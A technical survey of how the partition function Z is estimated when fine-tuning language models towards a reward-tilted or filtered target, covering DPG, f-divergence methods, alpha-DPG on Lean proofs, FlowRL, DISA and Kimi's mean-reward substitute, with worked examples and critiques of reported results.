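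*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) estimates Z(x) separately for each prompt. Each round draws 32 prompts and samples 32 responses to each from the policy, or 64 responses for code. The estimate Ẑ(x) is the mean importance weight w of a prompt's responses, and each response's term in the gradient is multiplied by w/Ẑ(x). A small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero.

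Because the same responses provide both w and Ẑ(x), the M weights for a prompt add up to M whenever at least one response passes, and none can exceed M. On average, the update is the same as supervised training on one response picked from the batch with probability proportional to its weight. It moves the policy towards the distribution of such picks, which can be far from the target when M is small. But if the policy already matches the target, all the weights are equal and the average update is zero. A small batch therefore slows training but doesn't change the policy that training should end with.

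The first task was to translate English number words into digits in French. T5-small did this in 0.6% of its translations before training and about 70% after. On a code task, the share of Python functions that compile rose from about 40% to 65%. A version that used the same constant for every prompt did much worse on translation and summarization but nearly as well on compilable code. Korbak and colleagues found that Z(x) varies less between prompts, relative to its mean, for code than for summarization. This is what we would expect from the argument above, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

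They also measure each policy's divergence from the target using the policy's own responses. With 32 responses per prompt, the measured divergence cannot exceed ln 32, or about 3.5 nats. The original translation model passes only 0.6% of the time, so its average divergence must be at least 5.1 nats, and a measurement with 32 responses would understate it. This error is largest for policies far from the target, so it probably made the competing methods look better than they were.

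### Z inside the training signal

So far Z has only set the step size. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) shows how to minimize any f-divergence between the policy π and the target π⋆. The gradient is the average under π of f′(π/π⋆) ∇log π, where f is the convex function that defines the divergence. Since π/π⋆ = Z/w, −f′(Z/w) acts as a reward.

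| Divergence | Reward, up to a constant | Effect of an error in Z |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | w/Z | Rescales the step |
| Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π⋆) | log w − log Z | None on the average gradient |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(1 + w/Z) | Changes the relative rewards |
| Total variation | +½ if w > Z, otherwise −½ | Moves the threshold |

Under reverse KL, which reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes, log Z cancels for the same reason as in A*-PO.

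Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with an equal mixture of the two. An error in Z moves the method towards reverse KL if the estimate is too low and towards forward KL if it is too high. For example, with the right Z, the rewards of two responses with w = 4Z and w = Z/4 differ by 1.39. If the estimate of Z is ten times too low, they differ by 2.46, close to the 2.77 of reverse KL. If it is ten times too high, they differ by 0.31, close to the 0.375 of forward KL with the same wrong estimate.

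Such an error usually leaves the optimum unchanged. If the estimate is c times Z, the method follows the gradient for the function f(ct)/c. This function is also convex, so the resulting divergence is still smallest when the policy equals the target. Total variation is an exception because its reward jumps at a threshold. Suppose the estimate is twice Z and the policy gives every response at least half its target probability. Then no w exceeds the estimate, so every response gets the same reward of −½, and the average gradient is zero even though the policy may be far from the target.

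When the policy is very near the target, an error of a few percent in Z is enough to cause this. Go and colleagues found that minimizing total variation gave noisy gradients and converged poorly on a task where the base model started close to the target. They attribute the problem to the hard threshold, and an inaccurate Z could only have made it worse.

Their algorithm estimates Z with a running average kept from the start of training. GPT-2 writes the rarest of their required words, "Wikileaks", in about 8 texts per million, so the estimate takes 125,000 samples on average to rise above zero. They report that their estimates converged to the true Z. On the word constraints, training with Jensen-Shannon divergence brought the policy closer to the target than training with forward KL did, even as measured by forward KL. They suspect that the high variance of w/Z is the reason. Jensen-Shannon's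 more complicated dependence on Z evidently did no harm here, but each of these tasks has only one Z, which the method can estimate from all the samples drawn during training.

### A policy that has dropped a correct answer

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) compares divergences on an example with three possible responses, two correct and one wrong. The example also shows how an estimate from the policy can fail. The filter removes the wrong response, so Z is 0.66 and the target gives each correct response a probability of one half. The last column is the true standard error of Ẑ with 64 samples, as a share of Z.

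| Proposal | First correct answer | Wrong answer | Second correct answer | KL(π⋆ ‖ π), nats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33% | 34% | 33% | 0.42 | 9% |
| Policy A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.57 | 17% |
| Policy B | 1% | 10% | 89% | 1.67 | 62% |

Both policies are correct 90% of the time, but the base model gives the best estimate of Z.

Under policy B, the first correct answer has a weight of 33 and the second a weight of 0.37. In 53% of runs, the 64 samples don't include the first answer. The estimate is then about 0.33, half the true value, or 0.68 nats too low. Nothing in the sample reveals the error. The effective sample size is about 58 out of 64, and the estimated standard error is about 4%. If the policy produced the first answer only once in a million responses, 10,000 samples would almost always give the same wrong value, with an estimated standard error of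 0.3%.

The measured KL divergence is also wrong. A typical run without the first answer gives 0.11 nats instead of 1.67, so policy B appears closer to the target than the base model is. If we had saved the value 0.66 from earlier base-model samples and used it in the formula, the result would have been −0.09 nats. A KL divergence can't be negative, so this would have shown that something was missing. This is a good reason to keep a separate estimate from the base model, even if it is noisier.

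Khalifa and colleagues' test for replacing the proposal also offers some protection, because it uses samples from the old proposal. If the old proposal is still the base model, a third of the samples are the first correct answer, and the test will almost certainly reject policy B. The test fails if the old proposal has already stopped producing that answer.

In principle, forward KL training restores an answer that the policy rarely writes. Policy B seldom writes the first answer, but each time it does, the weight w/Z is 50, which makes up for this. If Ẑ comes from the same batch of four responses, however, the weight w/Ẑ cannot exceed 4. The average pull towards the first answer is then about 13 times weaker than it should be.

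### Filtering proofs with Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues train a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks them automatically. Their target is the base model restricted to proofs that Lean accepts, so Z(x) is the pass rate p. With a reward of 0 or 1, the reward-tilted model approaches the same target as λ goes to infinity.

They argue that reinforcement learning makes models less diverse because it minimizes reverse KL, which barely penalizes a policy for dropping some correct proofs. Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. The reward is

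(w/Z)^(1−α) − 1, with a cap of 10

The base model is DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which has 7 billion parameters. Training uses about 10,000 solvable problems from the Lean Workbook dataset, and testing uses another 200 problems. The table gives the average chance of success in one attempt and the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts.

| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
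| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |

Low values of α preserve more of the base model's range, and high values match GRPO. At 256 attempts, the model trained with α = 0.25 solves four more problems than the base model and 15 more than GRPO.

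### Four samples against 128

Each training step samples four responses to each of 128 problems and uses the same four responses to estimate Z(x). To test whether this estimate is too crude, Kruszewski and colleagues also trained with values computed beforehand from 128 base-model responses per problem. The larger sample showed no clear advantage. Computing those values for the whole training set requires about 1.25 million proofs, roughly twelve times as many as the training run.

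Four samples give a very poor estimate of Z. For a problem with p = 0.1, the standard error at the start of training is 150% of Z with four samples and 27% with 128, and two thirds of four-sample batches contain no correct proof.

The form of the reward probably explains why this matters so little. Apart from the cap, Z only multiplies w^(1−α) by a constant, and the −1 cancels when the method subtracts a baseline. An error in Z therefore changes the size of the policy's step on that problem but not its direction. If the estimate is ten times too low, the step is ten times too large at α = 0, 5.6 times too large at α = 0.25, and only 0.2% too large at α = 0.999.

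A batch without a correct proof does no harm either, because all four responses get a reward of −1, the baseline is −1, and the update is zero. The method sets a minimum of 0.0001 for Z, but the value does not affect the update in this case.

The cap also brings the two versions closer together. When Z is estimated from the same four responses, w/Ẑ is at most 4 and the cap never applies. With an accurate Z, a correct proof of a problem with p = 0.01 starts with w/Z = 100, which the cap cuts to the equivalent of 11. At α = 0, the experiment therefore compares weights of 4 and 11 instead of 4 and 100, so it tests two ways of limiting large weights as much as two levels of accuracy.

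It could also have missed a modest benefit. The test set has only 200 problems, and the base model's proofs are correct more than half the time on average. An accurate Z should matter most on hard problems, where four samples rarely include a correct proof.

### Would this hold for graded rewards?

With a graded reward, Z(x) still only rescales each prompt's step under forward KL or α-DPG without a cap. Estimating Z separately for each prompt becomes more important, because reward models may score all responses to one prompt higher than those to another. Adding 1 to every score for a prompt multiplies its Z by 148 at λ = 5, and a method that used one constant for all prompts would give that prompt 148 times the weight. An estimate from even four responses removes this effect completely, because the factor appears in both w and Ẑ and cancels.

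The small batch limits how fast the policy can move. In the normal example with s = 4, a base-model response with the target's average score has w/Z of about 3,000, but in a batch of four its weight can't exceed 4. So training has to approach the target over many rounds, each starting from a policy that is already partly tilted, much as annealing raises the reward weight in steps.

A more accurate estimate of Z would not fix this by itself. If the policy never produces some rare kind of high-scoring response, we could tell from the correct Z that part of the target is missing, but not which responses to reinforce. Using the extra samples for training would often help more than using them to estimate Z.

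The result for four samples should therefore also hold for graded rewards when Z only sets the step size, though Kruszewski and colleagues tested just one task and one base model. There is less reason to expect this for Jensen-Shannon divergence or total variation distance, where Z changes the relative rewards, or for a squared loss on stored responses, where an error in log Z shifts the value the policy has to fit.

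## DISA: estimates from a stronger model, fixed before training

FlowRL and DISA both train a policy with a squared loss that contains log Z. FlowRL learns log Z alongside the policy. DISA, which appeared in May 2026, estimates log Z before training from a much larger model's responses and then keeps it fixed.

### Trajectory balance

Both methods come from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build objects such as molecules step by step, with probability proportional to a reward. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced a loss for whole construction sequences. For a language model a sequence is a response, and the loss is

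(ℓ(x) + log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] − λ r(x, y))²

where ℓ(x) is a learned guess at log Z(x). The expression being squared is called the residual. If ℓ is exactly log Z, the residual is log(π/π⋆), which is zero for every response only when the policy equals the target.

When the responses come from the current policy, ℓ acts as a baseline, like the value estimate in A*-PO, so an error in ℓ does not change the policy's average gradient. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) shows that the update is then the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π⋆) with a baseline. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) shows that learning ℓ by gradient descent amounts to keeping a moving average.

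That average is usually not log Z. For a given policy, the ℓ with the smallest loss is

average under π of [λr − log(π/π₀)] = log Z − KL(π ‖ π⋆)

so it reaches log Z only when the policy reaches the target. At the start of training it is only λ times the mean reward, or 0.05 nats instead of 0.91 when p = 0.01 and λ = 5.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *Beyond Normalization*. They replace the base model in the loss with the previous copy of the policy, which keeps the log-ratio small, so the learned value divided by λ is almost exactly the current pass rate. They use this estimate to pick problems that the policy solves about half the time.

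### FlowRL

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) apply trajectory balance to reasoning, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens. A small, randomly initialized network computes ℓ from the base model's internal representation of the prompt. They use λ = 15 and eight responses per prompt. On six sets of maths problems, FlowRL averaged 35.6% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 32.5% for GRPO and 32.0% for PPO. With the 32B model, it averaged 48.4%, compared with 38.3% for GRPO and 43.3% for PPO.

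In practice, DISA multiplies the loss above by a clipped ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the copy that generated it. DISA also normalizes rewards within each group of eight responses by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If half the group passes, the rewards become +1 and −1, so λr has a range of 30 nats. Any other mix of passes and failures gives a wider range.

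Finally, they divide the log-ratio by the response's length |y|, because gradients otherwise explode on long responses. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, work out what this does to the target. The residual is now zero when

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(|y| (λ r(x, y) − ℓ(x)))

If every response has 2,000 tokens, the new target is a tilted distribution with a reward weight of 30,000 instead of 15. Liu and colleagues consider the distortion mild when lengths vary little. But if the base model's correct answers are equally likely to have 1,000 or 2,000 tokens, the new target gives the longer ones 61% of the probability at a pass rate of 0.5 and 93% at a pass rate of 0.01. The share rises because raising the probability of rare correct answers takes a large exponent, and the exponent is proportional to length.

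Dividing by length also stops errors in ℓ from canceling. An error η contributes η times the average of ∇log π/|y|, which is the gradient of the average of 1/|y|. Training therefore favors shorter responses if ℓ is too low and longer ones if it is too high.

### Replacing the learned value with noise

Liu and colleagues tested whether FlowRL needs its learned value ℓ by replacing it with random numbers of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, which matched the values the network had been producing. The average score rose from 35.6% to 36.2% with the 7B model and fell from 48.4% to 44.7% with the 32B model.

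Noise did so little harm to the smaller model partly because 1 nat is small next to residuals of about 15. Normalized rewards average zero within a group, so λr also averages zero, with a standard deviation of 15. The best baseline is therefore near zero, as the network's output was. The true log Z for a prompt with a pass rate of one half would be 14.3, so FlowRL's network had learned a baseline rather than the partition function. In the same paper, a constant ℓ scored 25.3%, barely above the untrained model's 23.0%. A constant near 0.5 should do at least as well as noise centered there, so the constant used was probably far from 0.5.

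Their own method, GFlowRL, sets ℓ to the group's average of λr − log(π/π₀) and scored 40.9%. Without limiting extreme residuals it scored 37.0%, so much of the gain came from that step. GFlowRL also used 16 responses per prompt, while the FlowRL scores match those in the original paper, which used eight. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) defends a learned Z for diffusion language models because it absorbs an offset that differs between prompts, but a group average would absorb much of that offset too.

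### Estimating log Z in advance

Wang and colleagues object to joint training because errors in ℓ feed into the policy's updates and nothing measures them separately. Log Z depends only on the base model and the reward, so it can be estimated before training. DISA does this in three stages:

1. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a model with 235 billion parameters, writes eight responses to each of 17,000 maths problems. Each response gets the weight π₀ exp(λr)/q, where q is its probability under the large model. The log-mean estimate is the problem's label.
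2. A small network learns to predict the labels from a representation of the prompt, by least squares.
3. The network is frozen, and its output g(x) replaces ℓ(x) while the policy trains.

DISA uses the large model as the proposal because the base model rarely solves hard problems. The small network can average out noise across similar prompts, but it can't correct the log-mean estimate's downward bias, because least squares fits the average label, which has the same bias.

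Reward normalization causes a further problem because DISA normalizes rewards within the large model's group when it computes the label, but within the policy's group when it trains. Suppose the large model solves a problem seven times out of eight and the policy solves it once out of eight. A correct answer then has a normalized reward of 0.38 in the large model's group and 2.65 in the policy's. With λ = 15, the scaled rewards are 5.7 and 39.7 nats. The gap between passing and failing is the same in both groups, so the target distribution is unchanged, but log Z differs by 34 nats. Wang and colleagues prove their results for a fixed reward scale and treat this difference as approximation error. This difference also changes during training as the policy's pass rate rises.

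### What an error does to a squared loss

If g is exactly log Z, the target is the only minimum of the loss, for responses from any fixed distribution that covers everything. Now let g = log Z + η, with the same error for every response to a prompt. The average loss over the policy's own responses is

average under π of [log(π/π⋆)]² + 2η KL(π ‖ π⋆) + η²

Wang and colleagues show that the target is still a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but may no longer be the minimum. When η is negative, the middle term lowers the loss as the policy moves away from the target.

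Their example has one prompt and two responses, A and B. The base model gives each a probability of ½, λ is 1, and the rewards are log 2 for A and 0 for B. Z is therefore ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, and the target probability of A is 2/3. With η = −2, the losses for different policies are as follows.

| Probability of A | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 2/3 (the target) | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.63 |
| 1 | 2.54 |
| 0 | 0.81 |

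Wang and colleagues compare the first two rows. The last row is more striking because the policy with the lowest loss always gives the worse response. Near the target, KL(π ‖ π⋆) is about half the average squared log-ratio, so the loss is roughly η² plus (1 + η) times that average. An underestimate of more than 1 nat therefore turns the target from a local minimum into a local maximum.

Ordinary training doesn't minimize this function, however. The calculation assumes that the gradient includes the policy's effect on which responses are sampled. Training code usually treats the sampled responses as fixed, so the average gradient is the one from the start of this section, which η does not affect. The problem in the example mainly affects methods that also differentiate through the sampling.

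With stored responses, the error matters in either case. If half the stored responses are A and half are B, the best fit gives A a probability of 56% with η = −2 and 95% with η = +2, instead of 67%. DISA trains on responses from a slightly older copy of the policy, so its errors should mostly cancel if it doesn't divide the log-ratio by length. Wang and colleagues state their guarantees for the undivided loss and mention that some implementations divide. They also describe the source of log Z as the only change from FlowRL's objective.

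They bound the effect of errors across all prompts. If σ² is the average squared error of g and L is the loss with the exact log Z, then

|loss with g − L| ≤ σ² + 2σ√L

At the target in the example, L = 0 and σ = 2, so the bound is 4, which is exactly how much the loss changes. But the bound doesn't limit how far the minimum of the loss moves. In the example, the minimum moves to the worst policy available even though the bound holds.

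### Results

Wang and colleagues compare DISA with FlowRL, GRPO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses probability ratios for whole responses. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.4% | 29.7% |
| GRPO | 32.8% | 49.4% |
| GSPO | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| FlowRL | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| DISA | 33.5% | 65.5% |

DISA and FlowRL score about the same with both models. With Qwen3-4B-Base, DISA's 0.7-point lead comes mostly from two small competition sets, while FlowRL leads by 2.2 points on MATH-500 and 3.3 points on OlympiadBench, which are much larger. On code, the four methods' single-attempt scores with this model are within half a point of each other.

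Another table in the paper gives DISA's average with Qwen3-4B-Base as 61.3%, which would put it below both FlowRL and GSPO. Each average matches the six scores beside it, so the two tables probably come from different runs or checkpoints. The 4.2-point difference between the two DISA averages is six times DISA's lead over FlowRL. In the second table, supervised training on the large model's correct answers reached 47.5%, far below either average for DISA.

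A language model also rated the variety of solution strategies for Qwen2.5-7B from 1 to 5. DISA scored 3.72, FlowRL 3.40, GRPO 3.02 and the base model 3.90. The judge was given eight solutions, but its instructions were written for 16. The conditions for the two lowest scores (at least 11 similar solutions) could therefore never be met, though the ranking may still be right.

### Probability ratios over long responses

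The ratio π₀/q for a whole response is the product of its per-token ratios, so small differences add up. Suppose the log-ratio averages −0.05 nats per token and the tokens are independent. Over 2,000 tokens, the total log-ratio has a mean of −100 nats. If it is roughly normal, its standard deviation is about 14, because the ratio must average 1. The largest of eight such ratios is typically around exp(−80), and the log of their mean is about −82 nats. By the exp(KL) rule, a reliable estimate would take about exp(100) samples.

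With rewards of 0 and 1 and λ = 15, log Z must lie between 0 and 15. In this example, even if all eight responses pass, the estimate is about 15 − 82 = −67 nats. Sampling from the base model would avoid the problem, because the importance weights would contain no probability ratios. Unless the base model's pass rate p is tiny, log Z is close to 15 + log p, which is 13.8 for a pass rate of 0.3 and 10.4 for 0.01. If none of the base model's sampled responses pass, the estimate is 0, which is wrong by at most 15 nats. The large model finds more correct answers, but the ratios can introduce a much larger error than the one it was meant to remove. DISA could at least limit each label to the range that the rewards allow.

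The large model's sampling settings make matters worse. Wang and colleagues sample at temperature 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely, and with top-p 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. They then recompute the probabilities of the responses under both models, apparently without adjusting for either setting. Suppose the large model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Temperature 0.6 changes these to 0.975 and 0.025, and top-p then removes the second token. The sampler therefore always picks the first token, but the recomputed probability under the large model is 0.9.

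Suppose a response has 200 such positions, the remaining tokens are certain under both models, and every reward is 0, so log Z = 0. If the base model gives the first token a probability of 0.8, every weight is (0.8/0.9)²⁰⁰ and the estimate is −23.6 nats. If that probability is 0.95, the estimate is +10.8 nats. Every run gives the same estimate, so neither repeated sampling nor the effective sample size would reveal the error. Markov's inequality no longer rules out large overestimates, because the weights do not average to Z.

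Recording the truncated distribution's probabilities would fix the mismatch, but the support condition would still fail. If responses sampled from the full distribution contain an excluded token once every 500 tokens on average, truncated sampling could produce only about 2% of those that are 2,000 tokens long. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation avoids both problems.

*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed training software and published recipes and found that 7 of the 55 that disclose their sampler train with a similar, uncorrected mismatch. In its experiments with truncated sampling, importance ratios removed only 2% of the resulting drift in the policy's entropy after one update.

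Even without truncation, the software that generates text and the software that recomputes its probabilities can produce slightly different values. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that these differences have a heavy upper tail in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DISA's large model is of this type. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the differences add up to a large mismatch over some whole responses.

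### The choice of eight samples

To choose N, Wang and colleagues drew 32 responses from the large model for each of about 500 problems and treated the estimate from all 32 as the true value. They computed estimates from random subsets. Going from two responses to eight cut the variance of log Ẑ by about 75% and the typical relative error by about 50%. Going from eight to 16 reduced the relative error by only about three percentage points, so they chose eight.

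Almost any average would show this pattern. Variance falls as 1/N, so quadrupling the number of samples cuts the variance by 75% and the error by half. The error falls slightly more for subsets of a fixed pool, because it must reach zero when the subset is the whole pool of 32. The flattening of the curve around eight is therefore little evidence that eight samples are enough to estimate log Z.

The pool may also lack important kinds of responses. If the large model writes one such kind 1% of the time, a pool of 32 responses has a 72% chance of containing none. In the normal example with s = 4, even 1,000 samples give an estimate almost a nat too low, so a 32-sample reference would be further off.

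The reported errors are surprisingly small. With ratios over thousands of tokens, we would expect one response to dominate the pool, and subsets of four would then be off by 175% on average. The largest errors Wang and colleagues describe for subsets of this size are a little over 80%. Either the two models assign unusually similar probabilities to these responses, or the implementation shrinks the ratios, for example by dividing the log-ratios by length.

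### Reward weights of 10, 15 and 20

Wang and colleagues varied λ for Qwen2.5-7B on code. Average single-attempt accuracy was 30.9% at λ = 10, 31.8% at 15 and 13.8% at 20. They attribute the drop at λ = 20 to the variance of the importance weights, which they expect to grow with λ until a few responses dominate the estimate.

For a pass-or-fail reward this explanation is doubtful, because the relative variance levels off once passing responses account for nearly all of Z. With normalized rewards and λ = 10, passing already multiplies a response's weight by at least exp(20), so raising λ to 20 should change the relative variance little. But the mismatch between the two reward scales grows in proportion to λ, from 34 nats to 45 in the earlier example. Training instability is another possible explanation. FlowRL did not collapse on maths even at λ = 30, where it scored 35.1%, so a strong tilt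 alone isn't enough to make this kind of training collapse.

### Why did the smaller proposal fail?

DISA's maths average with Qwen3-4B-Base falls from 65.5% to 37.1% when a 4-billion-parameter proposal replaces the 235-billion-parameter one. That is 12 points below GRPO, which uses no estimate of log Z. The proposal affects training only through its estimate of log Z for each prompt, so the smaller model's estimates must have caused the drop, unless the run failed for an unrelated reason.

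Wang and colleagues blame noisier labels. They argue that changing the proposal affects the variance of Ẑ but not its average. They rule out a failure of the small network because its error on held-out prompts was about 0.005 with either proposal.

That error seems too small if the labels are noisy. The network can't predict the random part of a held-out label, so its squared error should be at least as large as the noise variance. Normalization alone should make that variance far larger than the reported error. Ignoring the probability ratios, the label is 0 if all eight attempts in a group pass, because the normalized rewards are all 0, and 5.5 nats if seven pass. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, the label's variance over repeated groups would be about 9. The reported error must therefore refer to rescaled labels, or to labels computed differently from the published formula.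 The similar errors for the two sets of labels are evidence against the explanation if both sets were on the same scale, but the errors can't be compared if each set was rescaled separately.

A systematic shift seems at least as likely. With normalized rewards, the average label depends on the proposal. Ignoring the probability ratios again, if the large model solves a problem seven times in eight and the small model solves it once in eight, their labels are 5.5 and 37.6 nats, although the base model has only one log Z for that problem. The two proposals also write responses of different lengths and styles, which would shift the ratios by different amounts. Noise of about 1 nat did little harm to FlowRL at 7B, but an error of 30 nats would be twice the standard deviation of λr and would obscure the signal from the rewards.

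An experiment could separate the two explanations. It would first draw several groups of eight from the small model for each prompt, to measure the average label and its variance. One training run would then use the large model's labels with artificial noise of the measured variance. Another would use the small model's labels averaged over many groups, which keeps any shift but removes most of the noise. If Wang and colleagues are right, only the first run should collapse. Each run would need several random seeds, because the paper's own two figures for DISA differ by 4.2 points.

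One could also check the labels with less compute and no training by drawing a few hundred base-model responses for a sample of prompts, computing log Z from the pass rates on a fixed reward scale, and comparing the result with the labels from each proposal on that same scale. If the labels are off by tens of nats with both proposals, the large model's success can't be due to accurate estimates of log Z.

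## Kimi K1.5 and K2: the mean reward in place of the log partition function

DISA uses a 235-billion-parameter model to estimate log Z. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K1.5 and K2 without estimating log Z. It fit the policy's log-ratio with the usual squared loss, but replaced log Z with the mean reward of the sampled responses. The mean reward can be a very inaccurate estimate of log Z, but training with it seems to be more stable than training with the log-mean estimate.

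### The training step

Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe training in rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy writes several responses to each problem, and a copy of that policy serves as the base model π₀ until the next round. Up to a constant factor, the loss is the average over these responses of

[log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − λ(r(x, y) − r̄)]²

where r̄ is the mean reward of the responses to the same problem. Kimi Team first write the loss with (1/λ) log Z in place of r̄ and give the log-mean estimate for it. They then switch to the mean reward because it works well in practice, and justify this by noting that (1/λ) log Z approaches the mean reward as λ goes to zero. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) adopts the same loss for a model with about a trillion parameters.

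Each round tilts the policy from the previous round, so the tilts add up. With the exact log Z, the policy after k rounds would be the original model tilted with a reward weight of kλ. Training aims to raise the reward rather than to reach a particular distribution, which leaves some room to use a rough substitute for log Z.

The term λr̄ is the average of the log weights, so its expected value is below log Z, however many samples are drawn. The gap is exactly KL(π₀ ‖ π⋆), because log(π₀/π⋆) = log Z − λr. For p = 0.01 and λ = 5, the gap is 0.86 nats.

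For the same reason as in A*-PO, this error does not affect the average gradient at the first update of a round, when the policy still equals π₀, the model that generated the responses. It starts to affect it once the policy has moved away from π₀.

### Why an underestimate makes the updates smaller

Underestimating log Z makes the target probability of every response too high. This does not necessarily lead to larger updates, because the targets sum to more than 1 and no policy can match them all. With p = 0.01 and λ = 5, the target log-ratio is 4.95 nats for a pass and −0.05 for a failure. Matching both would make passes 141 times as probable and leave failures with 95% of their probability, for a total probability of 2.35. The best-fitting policy must therefore give some responses less than their target probability.

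Failures make up 99% of the samples, so an error on the failures raises the average loss far more than an equal error on the passes. The best fit therefore has its larger errors on the passes. It multiplies their probability by 16, compared with 60 for the exact target, and failures keep 85% of their probability instead of 40%. After one round, the pass rate is 16% instead of 60%.

If the policy fits each round's loss perfectly, the next two rounds bring the pass rate to 70% and 99%. The exact rule would reach 99.6% in its second round, so using the mean reward delays training by about one round in this example.

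### The exact solution

In a February 2026 blog post, Xu, Lu and colleagues say they were surprised by how little open research had compared Kimi's method with popular alternatives such as GRPO. Most discussions treated Kimi's method as ordinary training with a KL penalty whose base model is updated occasionally. Their paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning shows that the method uses a different penalty.

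They look for the policy that minimizes the loss with unlimited samples, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier κ for this constraint gives, for every response,

log(π/π₀) + κ π/π₀ = λ(r − r̄)

where r̄ is now the exact mean reward under π₀. The shortfall from the requested log-ratio is thus κ times the factor by which the response's probability changes. In the example κ is 0.135, so passes fall short by 2.17 nats and failures by only 0.11.

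Solving for the ratio requires the Lambert-W function. For a number z ≥ 0, W(z) is the number w that satisfies w exp(w) = z. It is close to z when z is small and grows slightly more slowly than log z when z is large. The solution is

π/π₀ = exp(a − W(κ exp(a))), with a = λ(r − r̄)

The exact rule subtracts the same log Z from λr for every response. Here the W term is larger for responses with higher rewards, so it penalizes them the most.

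There is no simple formula for κ, but averaging the first equation over π₀ gives a useful interpretation. The right side averages to zero and π/π₀ averages to 1, which leaves

κ = KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Xu and colleagues prove that κ is at most log Z − λr̄, the substitute's own error.

### A penalty that mixes two divergences

The same policy also maximizes

average reward under π − (1/λ) [KL(π ‖ π₀) + (κ/2) χ²(π ‖ π₀)]

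where χ² is the chi-square divergence, the variance of π/π₀ under π₀. To check this, one can set the derivative for each response to zero, which gives back the equation with κ, up to a constant that normalization fixes. Replacing log Z with the mean reward therefore adds a chi-square penalty to the usual KL penalty. The chi-square divergence grows with the square of the probability ratio, so it particularly discourages large increases in the probability of rare responses.

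The added penalty survives even when λ is very large. For a pass-or-fail reward, κ is then about p(1 − p)λ. The weight on the KL divergence, 1/λ, goes to zero, but the weight on the chi-square divergence approaches p(1 − p)/2. If P is the new pass rate, the chi-square divergence is (P − p)²/(p(1 − p)), so the objective becomes roughly

P − (P − p)²/2

with a small KL penalty. Its slope falls from 1 at P = p to p at P = 1. The last failures are therefore worth removing only as much as they would be with a reward weight of pλ.

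Xu and colleagues derive the probability ratios for large λ:

| Response | Exact log Z | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1/p − ((1 − p)/p²) exp(−λ) | 1/p − ((1 − p)/p) exp(−pλ) |
| Failure | (1/p) exp(−λ) | exp(−pλ) |

Both rules eventually multiply the probability of passes by 1/p, the largest factor possible, but the mean-reward rule gets there much more slowly when p is small. Its formulas are accurate only when pλ is well above 1. For smaller values we can solve the equation for κ numerically. With p = 0.01, one perfectly fitted round gives:

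| λ | New pass rate, exact | New pass rate, mean reward | Log-ratio of failures, exact (nats) | Log-ratio of failures, mean reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 16% | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 38% | −15.4 | −0.5 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 74% | −95.4 | −1.3 |
| 400 | over 99.99% | 98% | −395.4 | −4.1 |

The difference is much smaller on easier problems. For p = 0.5 and λ = 5, the new pass rates are 99.3% and 96.2%, even though the mean reward's error as an estimate of log Z is larger, at 1.8 nats. The size of this error is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the policy.

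### Sixteen responses and one pass

The comparison so far has assumed unlimited samples. Xu and colleagues argue that the mean reward has a further advantage when each prompt has only a few responses, because the log-mean estimate makes the regression targets fluctuate.

Suppose p = 0.01, λ = 20 and each group has 16 responses. Xu and colleagues compute each response's baseline from the other 15, to exclude its own reward. If none of those 15 pass, both rules give a failing response a target of 0, and training leaves it alone. If one passes, the log-mean estimate rises to 17.3 nats and the target drops to −17.3, so training tries to make the failing response about 30 million times less probable. Under the mean-reward rule, the target drops only to −1.33.

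Their error bounds describe this more generally. Let ε be a bound on the error in the observed pass rate, which shrinks roughly as √(p(1 − p)/N) when N is large. For the log-mean rule, the average squared error of the targets is at most

[min{(exp(λ) − 1)ε / (1 + (exp(λ) − 1)(p − ε)), λ}]²

with p − ε replaced by zero if it is negative. For the mean-reward rule, it is at most a constant times

λ²ε² + λ²p(1 − p)²

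Each rule's error is measured against its own ideal solution, so the mean-reward rule's different target policy doesn't add to its error. In the example, direct calculation gives a root-mean-square error of about 14 nats for the log-mean rule and 1.7 for the mean-reward rule.

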